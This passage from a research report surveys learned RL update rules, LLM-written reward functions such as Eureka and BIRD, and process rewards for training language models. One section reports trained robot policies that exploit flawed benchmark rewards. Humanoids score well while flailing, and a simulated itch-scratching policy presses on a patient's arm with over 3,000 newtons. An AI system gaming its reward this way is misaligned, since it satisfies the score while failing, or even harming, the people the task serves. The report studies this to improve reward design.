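Those benchmarks are similar in scale to the environments used in the search. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) tested Disco103 on much smaller problems. New agents trained for 4 million steps on two simple control tasks and four Atari games. They had small networks and, in the Atari games, read the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of the screen. Gaspard compared Disco103 with DQN, the deep Q-network algorithm from the mid-2010s, and with GREMLIN, a new rule found by a version of the DiscoRL search that needs less compute.

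| Average score of five agents | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 189 | 441 | 389 |

DQN beat Disco103 on four of the six tasks. Disco103's lead on Seaquest is small compared with the differences between individual agents, but on Qbert its score was more than twice DQN's.

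The test put Disco103 at a disadvantage in some respects. The DiscoRL search trained agents on images, with larger networks than the test used and for at least 20 million steps. In the final evaluation, Gaspard's DQN agents always chose the action with the highest estimated value, while the agents with learned rules sampled actions according to their probabilities. The results therefore do not contradict the large-scale ones, but they matter to someone with a small task and a small budget, who has the most to gain from a rule that needs little experience.

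With GREMLIN, Gaspard tried to remove the human game designers by generating games from random neural networks. One network determined how each of four actions changed the state, and others determined the reward. A game stayed in the pool only if a version of DQN could learn to beat simple action patterns in it. Sixteen of these games supplied 224.8 million steps of experience for the search. About a fifth of those steps, 43 million, were used to measure how well the updated agents performed, which the outer step requires.

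The trained rule outscored its own random starting version on all 16 training games, on four unused generated games and on the six human-designed tasks, but it learned more slowly than DQN. Part of the reward in each generated game depended on following a fixed, randomly generated strategy. On four training games in which a version of DQN had learned to beat that strategy, the GREMLIN rule had covered 74 per cent of the distance between random play and DQN's final score after 500,000 steps, compared with 99 per cent for DQN. It reached 98 per cent after 4 million steps. Acrobot, in which the agent must build up momentum before it can swing a jointed arm to its goal, took even longer. Almost no GREMLIN agent succeeded at 500,000 steps, though four of the five did by the end. The generated games give a reward at every step and last only 128 steps, so they may have given the search few examples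 of distant goals. Designers therefore also influence what knowledge goes into a learned rule when they choose the training games.

### When the task changes

Disco103 also keeps a memory that it updates throughout an agent's training, so the same frozen rule can treat two agents differently. In *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) investigated what this memory does in Catch, a game in which a paddle must catch a falling ball.

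One benefit is that Disco103 tolerates a wide range of reward sizes, which designers often have to tune by hand. When Luo multiplied every reward by a constant, Disco103 scored at least 0.8, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect, for every constant tested from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo also reset the memory to zero after each update, it reached 0.8 only for constants from 1 to 1,000. The agent's own history, and not just the original search, therefore helps make the rule's targets useful.

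Luo then changed the game halfway through training, after 87,000 steps, by either reversing the controls or moving the reward. Disco103 appeared to recover far better than DQN, but the comparison was uneven because both algorithms learn partly from a store of past moves, and DQN's store was much larger. After the controls are reversed, every old move in the store shows the wrong result for its action. A store of 100,000 moves still holds some of these old moves when training ends 87,000 steps later. Luo also used a store of 28,672 moves to match Disco103's, which replaces them all after 28,672 steps.

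| DQN's store of past moves | Disco103's lead, controls reversed | Disco103's lead, reward moved |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 moves | +0.516 | +0.484 |
| 28,672 moves, as in Disco103 | −0.090 | +0.070 |
| 100,000 moves, emptied at the change | −0.315 | −0.090 |

The lead is the difference in average score after the change. With stores of equal size, most of the lead disappeared when the reward moved, and it became a small deficit when the controls were reversed. DQN agents whose store was emptied needed an average of 9,600 steps to get back to a score of 0.8 after the reversal, compared with 46,300 for Disco103 agents. However, emptying the store at the right moment requires somebody to know that the task has changed, which gives DQN information that Disco103 did not have. The comparison with equal stores is therefore the fairer test of the two learning rules.

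The same study included DeepSea, a test of exploration with a sparse reward that becomes harder to find as the depth increases. Disco103 solved depth 12 in 12 of 15 runs, and DQN and A2C each solved it in 11. None of them solved greater depths reliably. In a separate test at depth 12, with 12,000 episodes per run, Disco103 agents found the reward at least once in 11 of 15 runs, while A2C agents found it in every run. Disco103 thus gave no clear advantage on problems like the door with the 20-press code.

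An agent's surroundings also change when its teammate is learning. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, trained Disco103 agents in pairs and then swapped partners to see which agent had improved. After short training on a navigation task, the team's return had risen by 1.07. When they paired the trained agent with its partner's original, untrained version, the return was 0.12 lower than at the start. The agent's own skill had declined, but its partner's improvement more than offset the loss.

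Disco103 did better in other comparisons with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams. When Luo and Li trained the navigation agents eight times as long, Disco103 overtook MAPPO with both the original partner and unfamiliar ones. In a cooking game, MAPPO agents scored 18.5 with their training partners but 3.0 with unfamiliar ones, partly because they kept colliding. Disco103 agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. Disco103 was discovered using single-agent games, yet its agents learned less rigid habits than agents trained with the hand-written MAPPO.

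### Update rules written as code

DiscoRL's rule is a neural network, so people cannot easily read it. An evolutionary search can instead use a language model to write update rules as ordinary code. The language model proposes changes to a rule, and a program tests each new version by training agents with it.

In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) looked for new kinds of learning rules by forbidding the standard ingredients, including bootstrapped value estimates. They had GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, which newer models have since overtaken, rewrite one component of a rule at a time or combine two rules. They tested each candidate rule by training 25 agents with it, five on each of five tasks. Only the rules from GPT-5.2 were competitive.

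The two best rules learn a model of the environment and use short plans made with that model to train the policy. Sygkounas and colleagues compared them with four standard algorithms, PPO, A2C, DQN and SAC, on ten tasks. At least one of the new rules beat all the standard algorithms on three tasks and tied for the best score on two. Both fell short of the best standard algorithm on the other five, including two of the harder ones. On one of these, a simulated walking robot, the better rule scored 1,604 and SAC scored 4,595. Each score is the agent's best during training, after extra tuning of the new rules for each task, and many agents did not stay at that level. The scores are therefore better evidence of how well the rules can perform than of how quickly or reliably they get there.

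*RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) started from working algorithms instead. A language model edited five parts of the code, including the value targets, loss functions and reward processing, first one at a time and then together. The search improved the final score on all 26 task-algorithm combinations. With the same amount of training experience as the original algorithms, the median gain was 40 per cent for SAC, 84 per cent for PPO and 32 per cent for DQN.

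Much of this gain depended on starting from Li and colleagues' own basic implementations. When they repeated the search on nine tasks, starting from stronger public versions of SAC, every score rose, but the median gain was 2.6 per cent. On a simulated running robot, the first search raised the score from 5,094 to 9,054, and the second raised it from 11,002 to 11,065. On four of the nine tasks, the program evolved from the basic version still scored lower than the unmodified public version.

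Chance also makes small gains hard to interpret. One evolved program for picking up and placing an object scored 2.9, 2,887 and 3.9 in three training runs that differed only in their random numbers. Li and colleagues chose each winner from five finalists by its average over three runs, which favours lucky programs. Changes that recur across separate searches are stronger evidence. Sixteen of 17 winning SAC programs and all five winning PPO programs replaced the usual squared error in the value loss with a function that gives less weight to extreme errors.

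A rule that works on the tasks used to find it may still fail on others. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, point out that most benchmarks for automated discovery test an algorithm on the problems it was developed for. They built a generator of discovery tasks that hides the test problems until the search is over, and the discovered algorithms often did worse on the hidden problems. Sygkounas and colleagues left five of their ten comparison tasks out of their search, and on those five the new rules won once and tied once. Searching with a wider range of tasks helps here, as it did for DiscoRL. When Goldie and colleagues used a wider range of generated tasks to tune the instructions for a language model acting as a researcher, the model found better algorithms, even in areas of machine learning that the tuning had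 not covered.

### How many agents repay a search?

The number of later agents needed to recover the cost of a search is

agents needed = experience used in the search / experience saved per agent

According to Gaspard, Disco57 reached its best reported form after about 600 million steps on each of 57 games, or roughly 34.2 billion steps in total. The longest training runs in that search lasted 200 million steps. Suppose the discovered rule halves the experience a new agent needs for a run of this length. Each agent then saves 100 million steps, so 342 agents would save as many steps as the search used. If an agent would otherwise need only 4 million steps, halving saves 2 million, and it would take 17,100 agents. These savings are hypothetical. If DQN learns a task faster than the discovered rule does, training more agents with the rule on that task will never make up for the steps used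 in the search.

Smaller searches need fewer later agents to make up for the computing they use, provided that their results speed up training at all. GREMLIN's search used 224.8 million steps, so if its rule saved each agent 2 million steps, it would take 112 agents to recover them. However, the rule was slower than DQN on most tasks. For RLDiscover, Li and colleagues estimate that fully testing 230 candidate programs would take 1,330 GPU-hours, or about 1.9 hours per training run. They reduced this to 87 GPU-hours by testing most candidates in a single run of 50,000 steps and giving only the finalists three runs of a million steps each. The search therefore used as much computing as about 45 ordinary training runs, not counting the language model. If its result halved the training time of later agents, about 90 of them would have to be trained to save as much computing as the search used.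 Sygkounas and colleagues trained every candidate in full. Each generation took about 30 hours on four GPUs, so ten generations used about 1,200 GPU-hours.

An outside user can train an agent with the Disco103 rule without paying for any of its discovery, because Google DeepMind paid for the DiscoRL search and released the code and the rule under an open licence. But someone who uses RLDiscover to evolve a program for one robot has to recover the cost on that robot, unless the program also works on others. The research behind DQN and PPO also cost money, and learning curves leave that out, just as they leave out the cost of writing rewards by hand.

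Steps also don't fully measure the resources that discovery uses. A step in a meta-gradient search takes more computing and memory than a step of ordinary training, because the search differentiates through an agent's updates. The search for Disco103 used 2,048 of Google's specialised processor cores for 60 hours, or about 123,000 core-hours. An estimate based on steps is therefore likely to understate how many agents must be trained with the result of such a search before it saves as much computing as the search used.

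## Can language models write better reward functions than people?

DiscoRL's search began with random weights and needed billions of steps. A language model has already learned from text that a hand must reach a button before pressing it, so it can write a plausible reward function before any agent has trained. How much this helps depends on how well people write reward functions.

### How experts write rewards

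Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92 per cent had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports the same practice in driving research. The teams behind eight publications described their process, and all eight had adjusted a weighted sum of terms by hand until the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy.

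Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design a reward. Most were PhD students, and all had done research with reinforcement learning or passed an in-depth course. Each had an hour to train an agent in a version of Singh, Lewis and Barto's hungry-thirsty grid, where the goal was to keep the agent from being hungry for as many of 200 steps as possible. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The designers of the ten best agents received a $10 bonus.

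Participants tried an average of 4.1 different rewards, each made up of four numbers. Booth and colleagues checked whether the best policy under each participant's final reward was also the best policy for the goal. This was true for 83 per cent of participants when food and water were in adjacent corners, but for only 47 per cent when they were in opposite corners.

The main cause was that people rated how good each condition was and forgot that rewards add up. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, because the agent collects 0.3 on most steps and avoids the risk of a long walk at −1 per step. 83 per cent of participants rated conditions this way, and only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards accumulate.

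Participants also fitted their rewards to one algorithm. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did clearly better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. A deep Q-learning agent avoided hunger on about 138,000 of a million training steps with one participant's discarded reward, compared with about 1,000 with the reward that participant submitted.

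In a larger test, Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents under 5,196 reward functions. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking of the reward functions was almost uncorrelated with the old one (rank correlation 0.07). The result of a comparison between a person's reward function and a language model's can therefore depend on which one the training settings suit.

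Participants had only an hour with an unfamiliar grid, and a robotics researcher who spends weeks on one machine may do much better. But the grid was simple enough for every available algorithm to learn from the goal alone, and 97 per cent of participants still added hints.

### From source code to a trained policy

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated the trial and error with GPT-4, then a leading language model. Their method treats the reward as a program to search for:

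1. GPT-4 reads a short description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward, and writes 16 reward functions in Python.
2. A training program trains a policy under each reward that runs without errors.
3. The program scores each policy on the task's own measure, such as its success rate, and keeps the reward that produced the best one.
4. GPT-4 receives that reward, together with a record of how each of its terms and the task score changed during training, and writes 16 revisions.

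*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one real round of this loop, with eight candidate rewards for a simulated arm that has to press a button. All eight passed the automatic code checks, and each was used to train a policy for a million steps. The best policy pressed the button in 89 per cent of attempts and the worst in none. The language model then received the winning reward and the training record of its terms for reaching, pressing and centring, and revised the reward.

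The record of each reward term matters because a success rate of zero doesn't show what went wrong. If the reaching term climbs early and the pressing term never moves, the arm is hovering over the button and the pressing term needs revision. When Ma and colleagues removed these records and reported only the task score, the average result over nine tasks fell by 28.6 per cent. Two rounds of 16 candidates also beat one round of 32, so revising candidates helped more than generating extra first attempts.

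*A Bird's-Eye View* later tested ten tasks for a simulated arm and found this advantage only on the harder ones. With 16 candidates in total, the number of rounds made no difference on seven tasks. On the other three, including inserting a peg and picking up an object, a single round did worst.

### Eureka against the experts

Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards on 29 simulated tasks with those hand-written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. Eureka's rewards did as well or better on all nine tasks in one benchmark and on 15 of the 20 tasks for a pair of robot hands, or 83 per cent of tasks overall. The average normalised improvement was 52 per cent.

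The comparison favoured the experts in that the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned to make their rewards work. But Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, each with five rounds of 16 candidates, which gave Eureka the advantage of choosing from up to 400 rewards using the same measure that decided the comparison. Nobody recorded how many rewards the experts had tried. GPT-4's rewards were on average worse than the experts' at first, and overtook them only after several rounds. The result is therefore evidence for a language model combined with a large search, not for the language model's judgement alone.

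*Text2Reward* (2023) uses a language model to write a dense reward from a stated goal and a compact description of the environment. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, policies trained with these rewards did about as well as or better than policies trained with expert-written rewards, in both success rate and learning speed.

People and language models also seem to be good at different parts of reward design. When Ma and colleagues gave Eureka the expert's reward as its starting point, the resulting reward beat both the expert's and the one Eureka wrote without it on every task they tried. They suggest that designers usually know which quantities matter, such as the distance between fingertip and pen, but are less skilled at turning them into a reward. The mistakes in the study by Booth and colleagues fit this explanation.

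Some of the language model's knowledge could be memorized from the experts' code. Ma and colleagues consider this unlikely for GPT-4, because the benchmarks appeared around or after the end of its training data. Memorization is harder to rule out for Claude Opus 5, which wrote the rewards in *A Bird's-Eye View*, because those benchmarks had been public for years. The paper measured how far the model's rewards were from the benchmarks' own, on a scale where 0 means that two rewards have the same best policies. On the ten arm tasks, rewards from three of the four search methods tested stayed at about 0.2, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Further rounds improved the policies without bringing the rewards any closer. We cannot tell from these distances whether the early closeness came from memorization or from understanding the task.

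### Six methods with the same budget

Eureka had many successors, each evaluated on its own tests. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* rebuilt 14 methods in one program, BIRD, and compared six of them on 21 tasks. The tasks involved tabletop arms, simple walking and swimming bodies, humanoids, and robots that care for a patient. Within each group of tasks, every method used the same learning algorithm, and all but one method trained 40 policies per search.

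REvolve was the strongest method. It keeps several separate populations of reward functions and produces new ones by altering or combining them. It led on three of the four groups and came second to RDA on the humanoids. No other method consistently beat the rest. CARD trained only one candidate per round and used about a tenth of the experience. It scored lower, but by less than the difference in experience would suggest.

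The BIRD team then tested 30 design choices by switching each one on in up to three methods, over nine tasks. Four clearly helped:

- evaluating the policy from the point in training where it scored highest on its own reward, instead of the final policy;
- summarising the feedback before the language model reads it;
- ranking candidates by task success;
- showing the language model the last four turns of the search.

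The other 26 choices, including tips on reward writing and larger populations, had no clear benefit. With 30 comparisons, chance alone would make about one useless choice look helpful, so most of the four that looked helpful probably are, but this isn't certain.

To test whether simple choices improve results when combined, the team started from RDA, in which a vision-language model rates how well each policy did the task from frames of its behavior. They tried 24 variations on four tasks. In the best variation, ERA-U, the language model writes down its idea before the code. The vision-language model is given the simulator's measurements as well as the frames, and it scores on a continuous scale. A new reward replaces the old one only if it does better, and ERA-U uses the policy from the best point in training. ERA-S is identical except that it ranks candidates with the benchmark's own reward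 or success test.

ERA-S ranked first overall and ERA-U second, even after the team removed every task used in development. Of the 20 tasks left after excluding one that every method solved, ERA-S had the best average on nine and ERA-U on three, they tied on one, and older methods led on seven. Finding the recipe also took a lot of computation, roughly 7 billion steps across the 24 variations.

These experiments compare search methods with each other, not with policies trained on the experts' rewards, so they cannot update Eureka's 83 per cent figure. They do show that the search still relies on people, since most methods used a human-written reward to choose their winners in three of the four groups of tasks.

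### Flailing gaits and a patient's arm

A search can select only for what its score measures, so two of the paper's authors watched 257 clips of trained policies, without knowing which method produced each one, and rated whether the robot did the task and whether it did so in the way they expected.

The raters' scores for task completion had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark score on the tabletop tasks, but only 0.36 for the care robots and 0.26 for the humanoids. Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned at least 75 per cent of the full benchmark reward for walking or crawling, but the raters judged all nine unnatural, and the robots flailed their limbs as they moved. In the care tasks, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the simulated arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

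Two raters are enough to show that such failures exist, and the force figure comes from the simulator, so it doesn't depend on raters. For the humanoids, the team wrote two simple programs by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place, and both earned rewards comparable to those of the trained policies. The benchmark's hand-written reward is therefore at fault, and a person who tuned a policy to the same score could encounter the same problem.

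Two raters are too few to establish how common the problem is or which method produces the most acceptable behaviour. Both had worked on the paper and knew the purpose of the study. They rated only 24 of the same clips for completion and 17 for naturalness. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 for completion but 0.54 for naturalness, so even these two often disagreed about what looks natural.

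A vision-language model is not yet a good substitute for human raters. On high-scoring policies, the model's ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters, partly because contact force and speed are hard to see in a video. This weakens methods such as RDA and ERA-U when they have to choose between a good policy and a very good one.

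People can supply some of what the score leaves out. Ma and colleagues had a person describe what was wrong with a simulated humanoid's running, and GPT-4 revised the reward after each comment. The person asked for a safer and more stable run, which a score for speed does not measure. The resulting gait was slightly slower than the one from the automatic search, but a large majority of 20 people who had not seen the robot before preferred it.

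### A quick reward from a slow search

A reward that trains a new agent quickly may still take many training steps to find. *A Bird's-Eye View* gives the example of a search with five rounds of ten candidates, each trained for a million steps, which uses 50 million steps. If an ordinary agent also needs a million steps, a reward that halves the training time would have to train 100 later agents to save as many steps as the search used. With the 400 candidates that Eureka could train per task, at the same number of steps each, it would have to train 800.

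Experience is quick to collect in a fast simulator, and Eureka relied on one that speeds up training by as much as a factor of a thousand. Collecting it takes longer for complex bodies. The humanoid searches in *A Bird's-Eye View* took about 24 GPU-hours each. Across all of that paper's main experiments, an average search also used about 130 language model calls and 1.5 million tokens.

The case for using a language model is stronger when no hand-written reward works. Ma and colleagues used a Eureka reward to train a simulated hand to spin a pen, which nobody had managed before. The reward was not enough by itself. They first trained the hand to turn the pen to random positions and then trained it further on the spinning sequence. Without the first stage, the hand could not complete a single cycle.

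Most newer methods try to find a better reward with the same number of trained policies. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, arrange all the rewards tried so far in a tree, where each branch is a line of revisions. Eureka always revises the latest winner. RF-Agent adds a bonus to the score of rewards it has rarely revisited, and the bonus shrinks as the search goes on. Leaving out a further term, in which the language model rates its own reward, the value of a branch is

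score + λ√(2 ln(N + 1)/n)

where n is the number of visits to the branch, N the number of visits to its parent and λ the weight of the bonus. Suppose one branch scores 0.8 after ten visits and another scores 0.3 after one, so N is 11. With λ = 0.5 their values are 1.15 and 1.41, and the search tries the weaker branch again. With λ = 0.1 they are 0.87 and 0.52, and it returns to the stronger one.

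*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) saves the parts of a reward instead. A language model writes named components, such as a term for gripping, and stores them in a pool. Each component's weight depends partly on the language model's assessment and partly on how closely the component rose and fell with task performance during training. If a round makes the results worse, the program restores the previous pool.

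Both papers report large average gains over Eureka on seven tasks from the same benchmark, with about 80 trained policies per method. They use a scale on which 0 is the result of training on the task score and 1 is the result of training on the expert's reward. But one task, in which a robot arm opens a cabinet, dominates the averages. Training on the expert's reward scored only 0.11 there, and training on the task score scored 0.04, so MLREF's near-perfect 0.997 becomes 13.7 on this scale. The comparison changes when the averages are recalculated without the cabinet task.

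| Experiments | Method | All seven tasks | Without the cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, with GPT-4o | Eureka | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| | REvolve | 2.03 | 1.11 |
| | RF-Agent | 2.68 | 1.34 |
| Liu and colleagues, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Eureka | 2.14 | 1.64 |
| | RF-Agent | 2.63 | 1.49 |
| | MLREF | 3.29 | 1.56 |

RF-Agent kept a modest lead in its own experiments, but in the MLREF experiments Eureka outperformed both newer methods. On ten further tasks for two robot hands, MLREF had the highest average success rate, 0.708 against 0.664 for Eureka, but it was the best method on only two of them. Opening the cabinet reliably is an achievement, but these results don't show that the newer searches are generally better. They are consistent with BIRD's finding that elaborate additions seldom help everywhere.

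The choice of language model makes a large difference. When Liu and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the older GPT-4o, MLREF kept only 41 per cent of its performance on three tasks, a bigger loss than removing any part of the method caused. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, Eureka and REvolve fell below half of the expert's success rate on three of the two-handed tasks, even with 512 trained policies per search, while RF-Agent matched the expert or did slightly better. Much of the information in these rewards therefore comes from the language model's training, which its developer paid for, but a better search can make up for some of what a weaker model lacks.

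None of this reduces the number of policies to train, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge for RF-Agent, but shorter trial runs reduce the computation for each one. Liu and colleagues trained each of their 81 candidates for 3,000 rounds of updates and each final policy for 20,000, so the whole search took about as much training as 12 final policies. However, a reward that looks good early in training may not stay good.

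Revising an existing reward function instead of designing a new one also saves work. In *ERFSL*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) have a language model read the training logs and correct only the weights of the reward terms. In a simulated task with several goals, this took 5.2 rounds on average to meet the user's requirements, even when one weight was wrong by a factor of 500. In *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Mo (2026) reuses similar reward components and tunes each one separately with Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that uses the results so far to pick the next values to test. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) limits an AI agent to a fixed number of trained rewards and lets it decide how many to test at a time.

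Rejecting bad rewards before training would save more, but it has become difficult because current models rarely write obviously bad ones. While developing ERA-U, the BIRD team checked whether each candidate gave an expert demonstration more reward than random behaviour. All of the roughly 600 candidates passed, but rewards that pass such tests can still train very different policies.

In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o divides a task into subtasks, such as moving to an object and grasping it, and writes code that recognises the current subtask and measures progress within it. It does this in a single interaction, without the search. The agent receives a potential-based reward for changes in progress, a bonus for success, and the name of the current subtask as an input.

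On two long manipulation tasks, agents trained this way succeeded almost every time, while the competing methods, including expert-written rewards, succeeded less than 15 per cent of the time. Adding the subtask names to the experts' rewards brought little or no improvement, so the names do not explain the gap. Because the method does not compare candidate reward functions, it uses only the experience gathered in training the final agent. But it needs a task with recognisable stages and a simulator that reports every object's position, and if GPT-4o misjudges a stage, no later round corrects the error.

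## Do rewards for partial progress pay for themselves?

GPT-4o could write code to measure a robot arm's progress through a task because the simulator provides the position of every object. There is no comparable way to measure progress through a half-written proof, so developers who train language models to reason often reward only what a program can check at the end, such as the final number in a mathematics problem or whether code passes its tests.

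A widely used algorithm for this is *group-relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO. The language model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, and each receives a reward R of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO converts these rewards into *advantages*:

A = (R − group average) / group standard deviation

Training then makes every token of a solution more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. If two solutions out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is 1.73 for the correct solutions and −0.58 for the others. A wrong solution gets −0.58 on every token, even if its only mistake is in the last line.

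If all eight solutions are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens 92 per cent of the time on a problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts. Early in training, agents with long tasks often fail every attempt in a group. *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to do household chores in ALFWorld, a text game with up to 50 steps per attempt, and to buy products on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. In the first round of training, every attempt failed in 9 of 16 groups in ALFWorld and in 14 of 16 in WebShop.

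A *process reward* scores the steps of an attempt, so it can distinguish useful steps from useless ones even when the attempt fails. But producing the scores can take more computation than the training they are meant to speed up.

### Where do the step scores come from?

Human labour was the first large source of labels for partial progress. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues had people label each step of many mathematical solutions, producing the PRM800K dataset (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*). Such labels are expensive, so other researchers replaced them with sampling. A program gives the language model a partial solution, has it write several continuations, and scores the partial solution by the share of continuations that reach the correct answer. Labels made this way are often worse than human ones.

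Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argued that a step's score should measure the change it makes:

progress = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it

Suppose one step lowers a solution's chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55, and another step raises a different solution's chance from 0.20 to 0.40. If each step's score is the chance of success after it, the harmful step scores higher because its solution started from a better position. Progress scores, which measure the change in that chance, are −0.05 for the harmful step and +0.20 for the helpful one.

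The result depends on whose chance of success the program estimates. Using the model's own chance adds nothing on average, because an ordinary policy-gradient update already weights each step by its effect on the model's success. Setlur and colleagues therefore use a different policy, called the *prover*. A prover that always succeeds or always fails, whatever point it starts from, gives every step a score of zero. One good choice is a prover that makes K attempts and keeps the best. If a step raises the model's own chance from 0.1 to 0.2, it raises the chance of a prover with four attempts from 0.34 to 0.59, a larger difference that is easier to detect. With 100 attempts, the prover almost always succeeds either way, so the difference nearly disappears.

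Setlur and colleagues trained a network to predict the prover's progress and added its scores to the outcome reward. In tests on Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, reinforcement learning with the added scores needed five to six times fewer samples than with an outcome reward model and produced models that were more than 6 per cent more accurate. Earlier automatic step rewards had brought gains of only 1 to 2 per cent. However, the researchers first had to sample solutions and continuations from the prover to train the network.

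*Implicit* process rewards need neither step labels nor continuations. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), a language model learns from whole solutions marked right or wrong, with the reward for a solution y defined as

log [probability of y under the trained model / probability of y under the original model]

The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so this logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Each term can serve as that token's reward. A token whose probability rises from 0.3 to 0.6 gets log 2, or 0.69. Adding step labels to the training data brought no further improvement. The PRIME method keeps updating such a model during reinforcement learning, using the right-or-wrong labels that training already produces. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes PRIME's extra work as a forward pass over each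 batch of solutions, which takes much less compute than writing new continuations.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) instead trained a reward model so that its score at every token predicts its own final score. Given only the first half of each of two answers, the largest model picked the better answer 88.9 per cent of the time, up from 60.1 per cent with ordinary training. On ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical solutions, this method scored 44.9 and the best implicit reward scored 43.2, while a model trained on step labels scored 78.3. Step labels probably contain information that final answers lack, but the model trained on them was also larger, with 72 billion parameters compared with 8 billion for the other two.

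A stronger language model can supply a score for every token. In *on-policy distillation*, the method behind the seven- to tenfold reduction in updates that Thinking Machines reported, the student writes its own solution and each token earns

log (teacher's probability for the token) − log (student's probability for the token)

If the student chose a token with probability 0.5, the reward is −3.9 when the teacher gives that token a probability of 0.01, and 0.18 when the teacher gives it 0.6. McKay reports in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* that a model reached 70 per cent on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, with 1,800 GPU-hours instead of 17,920. Those savings require a teacher that can already do the task. They may also shrink on long tasks, where *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found the token-by-token scores brittle.

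### One question per step

In the ALFWorld and WebShop experiments, Fan and colleagues got step scores from Jev 1.13, a commercial *decision model* that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. It receives the task, a log of the attempt and the outcome. For each step, it answers whether that step made progress towards completing the task. If p is the answer, the step's credit is

c = (p − average) / max(standard deviation, 0.1)

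The average and standard deviation cover every step of all eight attempts at the task. If the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.25, an answer of 0.9 gives a credit of 2 and an answer of 0.05 gives −1.4. Training multiplies the credit by a weight and adds it to GRPO's advantage. The credit exists even when all eight attempts fail.

| Share of tasks completed | GRPO | GRPO with step credit |
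|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, rooms seen in training | 66.3% | 90.0% |
| ALFWorld, new rooms | 63.7% | 92.9% |
| WebShop | 59.1% | 72.2% |

In ALFWorld, agents trained with the step credit reached 80 per cent in validation after 70 rounds, whereas plain GRPO had not reached that level after 150. Scoring took less than 2 per cent of the training time and cost under $20 per run. The agents also learned to finish their tasks sooner, so a full run took over a third fewer environment steps than GRPO and less time.

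The experiments cover only two environments and one language model, with 1.5 billion parameters. Still, the credit also improved two newer algorithms, GiGPO and GraphGPO, which already have their own step-level terms. The gains with GraphGPO were smaller, from 88.6 to 94.0 per cent in familiar ALFWorld rooms and from 73.8 to 75.9 per cent in WebShop. The information in Jev's scores comes from its training data, which its developer has not shared with Fan and colleagues. Users pay for that information only through the price of each question.

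### Progressive point matching

A worked solution is another source of information about progress. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, use one reference solution per problem and divide it into *reasoning points*, which are intermediate results such as a lemma or the value of an unknown. As the agent works, a judge counts how many of these points it has reached. If φ(s) is the count in state s, each segment of the agent's solution earns the increase:

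reward = φ(s′) − φ(s)

As in potential-based shaping, the middle terms cancel when the rewards are summed over an attempt. This leaves φ(s_T) − φ(s₀), the final count minus the starting count. The agent starts with no points, so φ(s₀) is zero and the total reward equals the number of points the attempt reaches. The agent therefore cannot collect more by repeating itself or padding its solution.

On its own, this reward would favour copying the reference over solving the problem. Suppose the reference has ten points, the last of which is the answer. An attempt that follows it to the ninth point and then fails earns 9, while one that finds the answer by a shortcut, passing only two of the other points, earns 3. Fu and colleagues correct this by also counting a point as reached once the agent has reached every point that depends on it, since the agent no longer needs it. Every point in the reference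 leads towards the answer, so reaching the answer by any route earns all ten.

With this rule, the maximum total is n, the number of points, and the only way to earn it is to reach the answer. So if some policy always reaches the answer, the point reward and the outcome reward have the same best policies.

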